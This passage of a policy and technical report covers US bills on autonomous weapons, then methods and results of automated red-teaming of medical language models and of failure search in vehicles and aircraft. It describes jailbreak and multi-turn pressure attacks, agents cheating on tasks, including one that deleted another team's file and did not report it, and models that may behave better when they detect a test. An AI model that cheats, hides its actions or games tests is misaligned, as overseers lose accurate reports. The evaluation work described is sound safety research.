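Operators would have to take regular tests in identifying targets and engaging them by hand. This is a sensible answer to Bainbridge's problem that people who rely on a machine lose the skills they need to take over when it fails. Operators could also report doubts about a weapon or its controls without fear of reprisal.

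The bill would also set up a central repository for incidents, modelled on airlines' reporting systems. Units would have to report malfunctions, near misses, breakdowns between operator and machine, and any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Reports of cases where nobody fired would be valuable because they would record errors that people caught.

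Suppose a year's reports list 40 wrong selections, of which operators stopped 30. The catch rate appears to be 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If the same weapons also made 20 wrongful strikes that nobody recognised as wrong, the true rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. The repository would be better than having no count, but it would tend to overstate the catch rate, because an error that someone stops is easier to notice than a strike that everyone believes was correct.

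Finally, one clause provides that the bill must not be read as banning weapons that intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision "remains part of the operational design". A ship's crew has no time to discuss each incoming missile. The clause leaves unclear whether an interceptor that fails certification could still enter service. It also sets no minimum level of supervision, so a half-second veto like the one P. W. Singer described for C-RAM might be enough.

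### The rival bills

Senator Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers more systems than the directive or Kelly's bill. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select *or* engage targets without further human intervention, whereas the other two use "select and engage". It also covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or rank targets. An operator who picks from a machine-generated list may formally be in the loop, but the AI determines which targets are on it.

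The bill would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". Control is a stronger term than judgment, but the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the weapon's chain of command, who may be a general hundreds of miles from the fighting. That officer could be accountable for a whole class of engagements without having seen the data behind any of them.

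Each weapon would also have to keep to a set time, area and group of targets, and could not extend these limits without explicit human authorisation. If it could not finish within them, it would have to stop until people had reassessed the engagement.

Schiff and Kelly differ most on lost communications. Kelly's bill calls for a fail-safe that allows manual control when an enemy jams the weapon, but this is little help if jamming has cut a distant drone's only link to its operator. Under Schiff's bill, an uncrewed weapon that loses contact may engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. It could finish an attack on a chosen tank but could not look for another. This rule is much clearer, but it limits a weapon's ability to keep fighting through jamming, which is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

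Schiff's bill also comes closest to requiring automated testing. After a weapon enters service, testers would have to use automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" to check that updates had not damaged its safety features. Official test guidance would have to include a red-team assessment, and weapons would undergo cyber tests every quarter. But the bill does not require software to generate the attacks used in these tests. Defensive guns are usually exempt from senior review, and the bill would withdraw that exemption for guns that fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

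Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would forbid the department to develop, buy or use autonomous weapons, with a short list of exceptions. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but only by firing at military objects. The bill's definition of military objects excludes people, so these weapons could shoot down a missile but could not select a soldier as a target.

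Even the permitted weapons would need legal review and realistic tests against the countermeasures an enemy would probably use. For a wider group of "high-consequence" uses, including software that recommends targets for lethal strikes, a very senior official would have to approve deployment in writing. The department would normally notify Congress 15 days in advance, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill also requires that the accountable person have the "practical ability" to pause or override the system, a better test than formal authority. It would require adversarial testing of these uses only "where feasible".

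Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would restrict the uses of AI at issue in the Anthropic dispute. It would bar the department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI out of nuclear launches. The bill deals more with which decisions a machine should never make than with how engineers should test a weapon.

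### The committee texts

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a version of these ideas into its draft of the 2027 defence act in June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision Senator Kelly added to keep human authority over lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's language mostly follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, and takes substantial parts from Kelly's bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted it.

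The draft kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added requirements to make it more specific. Weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, include fail-safes for manual control, and record how they chose targets. The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and create an incident repository. The test director, whose office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would have to make sure weapons worked against adaptive adversaries.

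The committee still supported autonomous weapons. The same draft urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and called for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, the draft did not mention the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive a review once it became a legal duty.

The House draft is less detailed and would give the department a year to update its policy, compared with 90 days in Trump's memorandum. The new policy would have to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The House draft also differs by covering "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, so it could extend the policy to mission-planning software that does not fire weapons itself but influences where a strike will land and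 who is likely to be nearby.

| Proposal (June 2026) | Autonomous weapons | Adversarial testing | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Allowed; unsupervised ones need certification | Independent red-team assessment before fielding | No specific rule |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Allowed within set limits; most need two reviews | Red-team assessment in official guidance; quarterly cyber tests | A person stays in the chain of decisions |
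| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Banned, with listed exceptions | Tests against likely enemy countermeasures | No AI in choosing targets or launching |
| Senate committee draft | Allowed after senior review | Tests against adaptive adversaries | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate |

### Whether the control would be real

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that clauses like these preserve only the appearance of control, because the department decides which level of judgement is appropriate, what is practicable and when supervision suits a design. An officer can sign a deployment order, the weapon can choose and kill its targets hours later, and the records will show that a human was responsible. Some weapons that S. 4682 might allow would count as fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's old test, which applies that label if a weapon's supervisor can do too little to matter. *Congress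 Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues more mildly for robust guardrails in the 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

Kelly's bill suggests how its sponsors would answer the charge, because it adds duties that someone can check to a vague principle. These include training, records, red-team assessments and a certificate with an official's name on it. The flexible wording allows for weapons that have to act faster than a person can. A rule that a sailor must approve every shot would make a ship's last defence useless. It would not guarantee control in slower operations either, since an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day may examine none of them.

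The critics seem right about the qualifiers. A department that wanted to field a weapon with almost no supervision could probably do so under Kelly's wording. But replacing "judgment" with "control" would not fix this on its own, because either word can describe a person who has no time to act. Testing operators with deliberate errors and counting how many they stop would help more. Schiff's bill permits but does not require similar tests, which would check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing the bill's "may" to "shall" would do a good deal to answer the critics.

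### Nuclear launch

Drafters have left much less room for discretion over nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Neither commitment was a statute, though members of both parties in Congress had proposed a law in 2023 to ban nuclear launches without human control.

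The Senate committee's draft would prohibit AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Gillibrand's bill would also forbid using AI to select nuclear targets, a provision the committee did not accept. Schiff's bill adopts an idea from the 2022 review and would bar the department from removing a person from decisions critical to informing or executing the president's choice.

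These differences matter because a machine could influence a launch without making the decision. Suppose an AI warning system reports with 95% confidence that missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the report is false and the president orders a strike, a human has still made the decision, so the committee's ban would not have prevented it. Gillibrand's wording would not clearly prevent it either, since the system chose no targets. Schiff's would at least require a person in the warning process, though that person would need independent evidence, such as data from a second radar, to do more than pass the report along.

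### The Geneva talks

Other countries have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under a UN convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

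The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. More than 120 countries have supported a treaty. Many of them favour banning weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulating the rest.

China has supported a ban in principle, but it defines the banned weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves beyond what people expect. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it. Few armies would want a weapon that met them all, so the ban would restrict its supporters very little.

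Consensus gives each objecting state much power over the result. The experts could produce something close to the American directive, with reviews and a standard of appropriate judgement that each government interprets for itself. States that want a treaty could instead take the text elsewhere, as others did with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and adopt it without the major military powers. Those rules would probably be stricter, but they would not bind the countries building most of the weapons, and the states that joined would still have trouble checking one another's software.

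## Running automated red-team tests on language-model systems

The laws and bills that call for adversarial testing leave nearly all of the method to the tester. For a system built on a language model, such as the hospital's triage system, the tester has to decide which harms to look for, how persistent the attacking software should be and what counts as a failure. These decisions can change the result greatly, and two providers could each report an honest attack success rate after testing very different things.

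### The procedure

A sound test of the triage system would go roughly in this order:

1. The testers list the harms they are looking for. For triage, the list starts with a dying patient whom the system marks as routine. It should also cover less obvious harms, such as a string of false emergencies that keeps doctors away from a real one. Emergency staff need to help write it.
2. They state what an attacker or a careless user can do. An outsider might control a referral letter but never see the resulting ranking, while a hurried nurse can mistype a blood pressure. The number of attempts matters too, because someone who can send a hundred letters has a better chance than someone who can send one.
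3. They fix the failure criteria before any attack runs. "Unsafe ranking" is too vague. "Marks as routine a patient whom three emergency physicians judged to need care within ten minutes" leaves little to argue about afterwards.
4. Software generates the attacks, using only the access that the testers have described.
5. The software runs the attacks on the whole deployed system, with the hospital's own instructions, filters and patient records in place. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes tests in which clinical agents meet malicious material in the output of their tools as well as in direct requests. Each attack should run several times, since *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* warns that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible.
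6. A judge scores each run against the criteria.
7. The testers remove duplicates. Five hundred successful attacks may be five hundred wordings of one fault, and the engineers need to know how many faults there are.
8. Experts confirm the failures that remain. NIST, the US standards agency, worked this way when it looked for cheating in the records of AI agents' test runs. Software searched the records and people checked every case that the agency reported as successful cheating, though NIST cautioned that the software could have missed others.
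9. The provider repairs the faults, by retraining the model, adding a filter or limiting what the system may do. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a paper on a medical model, describes training it on about 10,000 adversarial queries in Chinese so that it would recognise and refuse dangerous requests.
10. The testers try again with attacks that nobody used for the repair, preferably from a different generator. They also rerun the tests that the system passed before.

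Rerunning old tests is useful because newer versions do get worse at some things. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023-era comparison of ChatGPT models in which 81 of 376 medical prompts got an appropriate answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from at least one later version.

With good failure criteria, testers sometimes don't need a model as judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measures how often coding agents cheat by satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Because human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable, Efroni plants an opportunity to cheat in each task and uses a program to detect whether the agent takes it. Testers of the triage system could similarly take a case that physicians have already ranked, change details that should not affect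 its urgency, and have a program compare the system's ranking with the physicians'.

### How software generates attacks

The simplest generator is a second language model prompted to write difficult inputs. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, had one model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, finding thousands. This method can test far more inputs than a team of people would write, and it suits faults that ordinary-sounding inputs can trigger. But the questions tend to resemble the attacking model's usual output, so if it rarely writes like a frightened patient with little English, the test will include few inputs of that kind.

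Search methods start from an earlier attempt, change it, and keep the versions that bring the system closer to failure. *The PIEE Cycle*, a red-teaming procedure for clinical decision-making, illustrates one such method, in which the attacking model reads each reply and refines its next prompt. Other methods branch from several promising attempts at once. Search is good at turning a near miss into a failure, but it can use up all its attempts near its starting point and miss a worse fault elsewhere. It also works best with a graded signal. If the search software receives only the label "routine" or "urgent", it can't rank failed attacks by how close they came, so the testers might give it the patient's exact place in the queue.

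Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model by rewarding it whenever the target fails. The attacker can become far more effective than a model that only follows instructions, but it also tends to repeat whatever works. When Perez and colleagues tried this, one of their attackers mostly asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Later methods therefore add a reward for attacks that differ from previous ones. This helps, but a hundred differently worded attacks can still exploit the same fault. Because the reward comes from the judge, the attacker may also learn to produce attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successful.

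Multi-turn agents hold a conversation and choose each message based on the last reply. They find failures that develop gradually, after the system has refused once or twice. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) used an automated pipeline to produce more than 50,000 such conversations in Japanese, based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. The median safety score across 22 models fell from 9.5 to 5.5 over a conversation, and models specialised in medicine did worse than commercial ones, according to *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026). Multi-turn agents cost more per case and are of little use for testing a product that takes one letter and returns one ranking, but any serious test of a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms should include them.

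### What tests of medical models have found

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest automated studies. It covered 15 models, mostly released in 2025, plus a sixteenth in the part that used MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models scored a median of 86% on MedQA. For each model, the attacking software took 100 questions the model had answered correctly and altered them with six tools. Some alterations added plausible wrong options or an impossible laboratory value, and others reversed the question to ask which treatment was *not* suitable. The software had up to five rounds per question and stopped once the model answered wrongly. After the alterations, the models failed a median of 94% of these questions, and even the most robust, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed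 69%.

The 94% figure depends heavily on how many tries the software gets. An attacker that succeeded 43% of the time on each try would reach 94% after five independent tries. In practice, most models failed within three rounds. Reversing the question was the most effective tool when used alone, but Pan and colleagues class it as a low-plausibility attack that tests understanding rather than simulating a clinic. Physicians also judged 14% of a sample of questions with added options to be invalid, so some of the failures were probably due to faulty questions.

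Pan and colleagues found more worrying results on realistic cases. They took 192 open-ended health cases with criteria written by doctors, and the software rewrote each prompt to try to make the model break a criterion it had previously met. Each attack used a single rewrite rather than a five-round escalation. For every tool, physicians judged at least 92% of a sample of rewrites valid. The six best models failed more than 70% of the time.

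To test for bias, the software added one sentence to 415 clinical cases to push the models towards a particular answer, for example by citing a senior colleague's opinion or a recent memorable case. This changed the models' answers 81% of the time, compared with 24% when the software changed the patient's ethnicity, income or housing. A changed answer is not always worse, but this may be the most relevant result for triage because referral letters are full of such remarks.

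Pan and colleagues also found that the models complied with 86% of 81 requests that would have breached patients' privacy, even without any attack. An instruction to obey privacy law reduced this to 67%. The study also reports factual errors on 74% of 131 prompts, all chosen because older models had failed on them. This overall rate should fall between the averages for proprietary models (63%) and open models (73%), but it exceeds both, perhaps because only one set of figures corrects for the detector's mistakes.

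Sheoran and Hao tested how models respond to repeated pressure. They began with 466 questions that a patient might ask, then had an attacking model press for a harmful answer over three more messages. The share of unsafe replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rose from 35% after the first message to 79% after the fourth. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 32% to 4%, and by the end the model's replies often pointed out the manipulation. A test with one message per conversation would have rated the two models as about equally safe.

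They also tried to fix the problem with a classifier that looked for dangerous requests and attached a warning for the model to read. This cut GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe replies after the fourth message from 79% to 27%. In a separate check, the same classifier flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions. A provider that reported only the drop in unsafe replies would be leaving out the main drawback. In a triage system, urgent patients could end up waiting behind false alarms.

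Other studies report much more favourable results. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 clinical scenarios, some with misleading or missing details, and found average scores from 0.79 to 0.98 out of 1. All of the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a medical AI company. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested and came second, though clinicians rechecked 10% of the responses. The results differ from Pan and colleagues' largely because these scenarios were fixed in advance, whereas Pan's software kept trying until a model failed.

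These averages hid some complete failures. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.97 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.89 and never scored below 0.53. Feier and colleagues argue that the worst cases matter more to patients than the mean. That seems right for triage, because a good average doesn't help a patient who dies before being seen.

*CareGuardAI* (2026), which describes a medical chatbot with added safety checks, reports the lowest failure rate, with 2 unsafe responses to 450 adversarial prompts (0.4%). The developers ran the test themselves on a fixed benchmark, so it does not show that the safety checks would withstand an attacker who could read the replies and try again.

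### What people find and what software finds

DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) describes a different approach, a crowdsourced exercise that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office ran with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts used fictional cases to test three unnamed language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

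That is about four findings per participant. Without the number of prompts, nobody can convert it to a failure rate or compare it with Pan and colleagues' percentages. The exercise was better suited to discovering kinds of failure than to measuring how common they were. Officials planned to build benchmark datasets from the findings for testing future products. This division of labour seems sensible, since people can identify what to test for and then use software to run the tests every week.

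Chang and colleagues ran a smaller exercise but published the totals. Eighty clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts, and reviewers with medical training judged 20% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate. Clinicians can suggest prompts that a generator working from a list of dangerous drugs and missed diagnoses would be unlikely to produce. One prompt asked for a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, for the doctor to leave in the lobby of the man's office, and GPT-4 wrote it.

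People also notice things that a judge model misses. In Feier and colleagues' study, the software overrated kind, fluent replies that left out a necessary safety step, including replies about chest pain and suicidal thoughts. Chang's reviewers compared two invented patient histories and saw that the model had given a white patient a supportive family, and a Black patient a divorce and strained relationships. Each history might have passed on its own. Software could compare thousands of such pairs, but only after someone had thought to include that test.

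Software is better suited to repetition, and it is cheap. Pan and colleagues report that their full set of tests costs about $33 to $42 in model fees, which is less than the cost of an hour of a specialist's time. People's results also vary a lot. In a public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A hospital that hired five testers could easily get five who would not have broken any.

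### When the judge is wrong

When few attacks cause harm, most of the runs a judge flags can be harmless, even if the judge is right 95% of the time. Suppose the testers run 10,000 attacks on the triage system and 100 of them cause real harm. A judge that is right about 95% of harmful runs and 95% of harmless ones will flag about 95 harmful runs and 495 harmless ones, because harmless runs are 99 times as common.

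| | 95% accurate on harmless runs | 99% accurate on harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless runs flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 99 |
| Total flagged | 590 | 194 |
| Share of flagged runs that are real | 16% | 49% |

With the less accurate judge, a provider that skipped expert confirmation would report an attack success rate of 5.9% when the true rate was 1%. Its engineers would also spend much of their time trying to fix faults that don't exist. If an expert needs ten minutes per flagged run, confirmation takes about 98 hours with this judge and 32 with the better one. The time saved makes it worth paying for a judge that wrongly flags fewer harmless runs.

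Neither judge flags the other five harmful runs, and experts won't catch them if they review only flagged runs. The experts should also read a random sample of the rest, although a sample of 500 would have less than a one in four chance of including any of the five. A second judge that works differently may be a better use of the money.

The testers can correct the overall rate if they know how often the judge errs. Pan and colleagues used a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for their results on factual errors:

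true rate = (share flagged + accuracy on harmless runs − 1) ÷ (accuracy on harmful runs + accuracy on harmless runs − 1)

For the less accurate judge, this gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, the correct 1%. But when harm is rare, the result is very sensitive to errors in the assumed accuracy. If the judge labels 94% of harmless runs correctly and the testers still assume 95%, the estimate doubles to 2.1%. If it labels 96% correctly, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring this accuracy to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 expert-labeled harmless runs.

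Few studies have that many. Pan and colleagues checked their three judges against physicians' decisions on about 200 to 260 cases each. Accuracy was 95.9% for the open-ended cases, 93% for privacy and 81.9% for factual errors. About 80% of the factual-error detector's flags were correct, but half of its test cases contained errors. If only 1% of answers were bad and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

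None of this undermines the very high failure rates in the medical studies. When most runs fail, a few false flags make little difference, and the MedQA test used an answer key instead of a judge model. Judge errors matter more as systems fail less often, so judges that were good enough for the models of 2025 may be inadequate for a triage system that fails once in a thousand attacks.

### How a required test can go wrong

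A provider that has to pass a test, and may design it, can make the result look better without falsifying anything.

A provider can make its system look safer by testing for fewer kinds of harm. Before the attacker applied any pressure, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies to 6% of Sheoran and Hao's questions about harmful treatments, but to 70% of those that invited a misdiagnosis. A test that covered only harmful treatments would have made the model look quite safe. The triage system's provider might likewise test only hostile letters and leave out patients who describe their symptoms in unusual ways.

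A weak attacker has a similar effect. When Sheoran and Hao used a fixed script of urgency, false authority and emotional appeals, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe replies reached 59%, compared with 79% for an attacker free to choose its tactics. Rewording the script to suit each reply hardly helped. The attacker can also be weak by accident. When the researchers tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacking model, it refused to write the final message in 54% of conversations, even though its instructions described the work as red-teaming. Their software passed those refusals to the target as if they were attacks. A target is unlikely to fail when it receives a refusal instead of an attack, so any such test needs to detect refusals and report how many attacks it actually carried out.

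Providers can also tune a system to a test they know. Suppose 40 out of 200 published attacks succeed, and the provider trains the system until none do. If another generator produces 200 new attacks, 35 might still succeed because the training left most of the system's faults in place. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk with their own set of tools. Keeping tests secret reduces the problem but makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality. A regulator could keep some of the attacks private until it has replaced them, then publish them. Some models may also behave better when they can detect that they are being tested, and private attacks alone would not prevent this.

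Finally, the provider can test the bare model instead of the product. Sheoran and Hao tested their models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product's maker writes), and they regard their results as a lower bound on safety in real products. This seems too optimistic. A product may have filters that block some attacks, but it may also read letters, laboratory results and old records, each of which gives an attacker another way in. The bare-model result could overstate or understate the product's safety, and the only way to find out is to test the system that nurses will use.

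### How widely models differ on one test

AI models can differ greatly on the same test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, published the first results from its tracker in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

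OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The developer was a poor predictor of the rate, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Small gaps are weaker evidence because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain most of the gap between Fable and Astra, but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

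Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the results harder to game. The results still provide little direct evidence about medical use, but there is some reason to treat cheating as a warning sign. InternetUA also reports an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. A hospital could reasonably use the tracker to rule out a model, but it would need its own tests before approving one.

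The number of attempts also matters. In Gray Swan's November competition, attackers broke the hardest model in 0.3% of attempts and the easiest in 11.4%. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. For a triage system that accepts letters from anyone, limiting how often each sender can try may help as much as using a better model.

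The tracker's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated only six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. If the triage system's provider replaced one model with the other, the nurses might not notice, but the earlier test results would no longer apply to the system they were using.

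## Searching for failures in vehicles, aircraft and weapons

Testers can send a triage system 10,000 hostile letters overnight without hurting anyone, but having pedestrians step in front of a car to test it would endanger them. Most of the search for failures in vehicles, aircraft and weapons therefore takes place in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) explains that simulation lets testers repeat rare and dangerous situations cheaply and run many at once.

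The attacking software changes the machine's surroundings instead of writing prompts. For a car, it can vary the weather, the light and the behaviour of other drivers and pedestrians. *AutoODD* (2025) describes an automated search through weather, seasons and backgrounds for conditions in which an aircraft's software fails to detect and avoid other aircraft. For a weapon, the attacking software can also add jamming, false position signals and decoys.

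Small disturbances can do a lot of damage because they trigger no alarm on board. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) concerns changes to a drone's sensor data that its integrity monitors accept as normal but that badly degrade its mission. For instance, a false satellite signal might shift the drone's apparent position by five centimetres a second, which would put the drone 60 metres off course after 20 minutes.

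Nobody can test every scenario, since ten settings with ten possible values each make 10 billion combinations. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides safety validation into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification, adaptive stress testing and importance sampling are methods for these three tasks.

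### Falsification

In falsification, testers write a safety rule as a formula that produces a score. The score is positive while the system obeys the rule and negative once the system breaks the rule. Software runs a simulation, changes the inputs to lower the score, and repeats until the score falls below zero.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each run's score is 120 minus the car's highest speed in that period. A run that peaks at 119.6 scores 0.4 and passes, while one that reaches 120.2 scores −0.2 and breaks the rule. Search methods need a graded score like this, which lets the software use the near miss to look for a failure.

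The search in this example sets ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Random values never broke the rule in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best specialised tool needed about five simulations on average. A language model, GPT-5 mini, broke the rule on its first simulation every time, because the inputs had names like "throttle" and "brake" that indicated how to set them. A smaller model needed about 25 simulations when its prompt identified the inputs only by number, and 1.4 when the prompt gave their names and the rule.

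GPT-5 mini matched or beat the best specialised tools on 14 of 21 rules. On four others, it never found a violation within its limit of 100 simulations, although the best tool found one in every attempt. Two of those four rules depend on which gear the car is in, so the score stays flat and then jumps, which gives the search no direction to follow. A provider that used only the language model could have reported a clean result on all four. A failed search is weak evidence of safety unless the tester shows that the tool can find faults of that kind.

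Even a successful search can mislead. Falsification, like search attacks on language models, tends to settle on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that falsification often performs poorly in traffic where many vehicles move at once. The search may also find a failure that no design could prevent, such as a crash with an oncoming driver who swerves into the car's lane at the last moment.

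### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, dealt with the swerving driver by searching for the likeliest route to a failure. A learning agent controls the surroundings and chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another pilot. Its reward has three parts:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more. Two disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each cost as much as one with a probability of 1 in 100.
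- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed a failure.

With a large enough bonus, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for more ordinary ways to cause one.

Lee and colleagues first used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They could not read the prototype's internal state, so the agent chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the same encounter, so engineers could study each failure.

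The agent found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Like any attack success rate, this figure does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, and the encounters also started from positions likely to lead to trouble. In one encounter, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to react, so the climb began from below the other aircraft.

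In other cases, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then have issued more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues thought these cases were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the agent when the new one fails and the old one doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%, but an average improvement can hide encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS would not have. The same comparison would suit the retesting after software updates that the Senate bills on weapons call for.

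### Importance sampling

To decide whether a machine is safe enough, a regulator also needs to know how often it fails. Suppose a danger, such as another driver running a red light, arises in 1 of 10,000 simulated trips, and the self-driving car crashes in 1 of 100 of those. It then crashes from this danger in one of every million trips. The relative standard error of a simulated estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 crashes. Plain simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce them.

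Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test than in real traffic, then corrects for this by weighting each crash. The weight is the scenario's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. If a scenario arises 1,000 times as often in the test, each crash in it counts as 1/1,000 of a crash.

| | Plain simulation | Danger 1,000 times as common |
|---|---|---|
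| Runs | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs that contain the danger | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Both tests contain the same 10,000 dangerous runs. The shorter test is shorter only because it includes fewer ordinary runs, which is a problem if some of the skipped runs would have ended in a crash. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every million trips that look ordinary, perhaps because low sun blinds its camera. The true rate is then about two in a million. The shorter test has about 90,000 ordinary runs, so there is a 91% chance that none of them ends in a crash and the estimate stays near one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In most of the remaining cases, a single crash at roughly full weight raises the estimate to about 12 in a million. The estimates are correct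 on average, but a regulator will probably see only one of them.

Dangerous situations in real traffic aren't labelled, so software has to learn which ones to make more frequent in tests. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to control the cars around the one being tested. Most of these cars drove normally, and the network decided when one of them should make a dangerous move. Ordinary training failed because crashes are so rare, so the researchers discarded the moments when no crash was near, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

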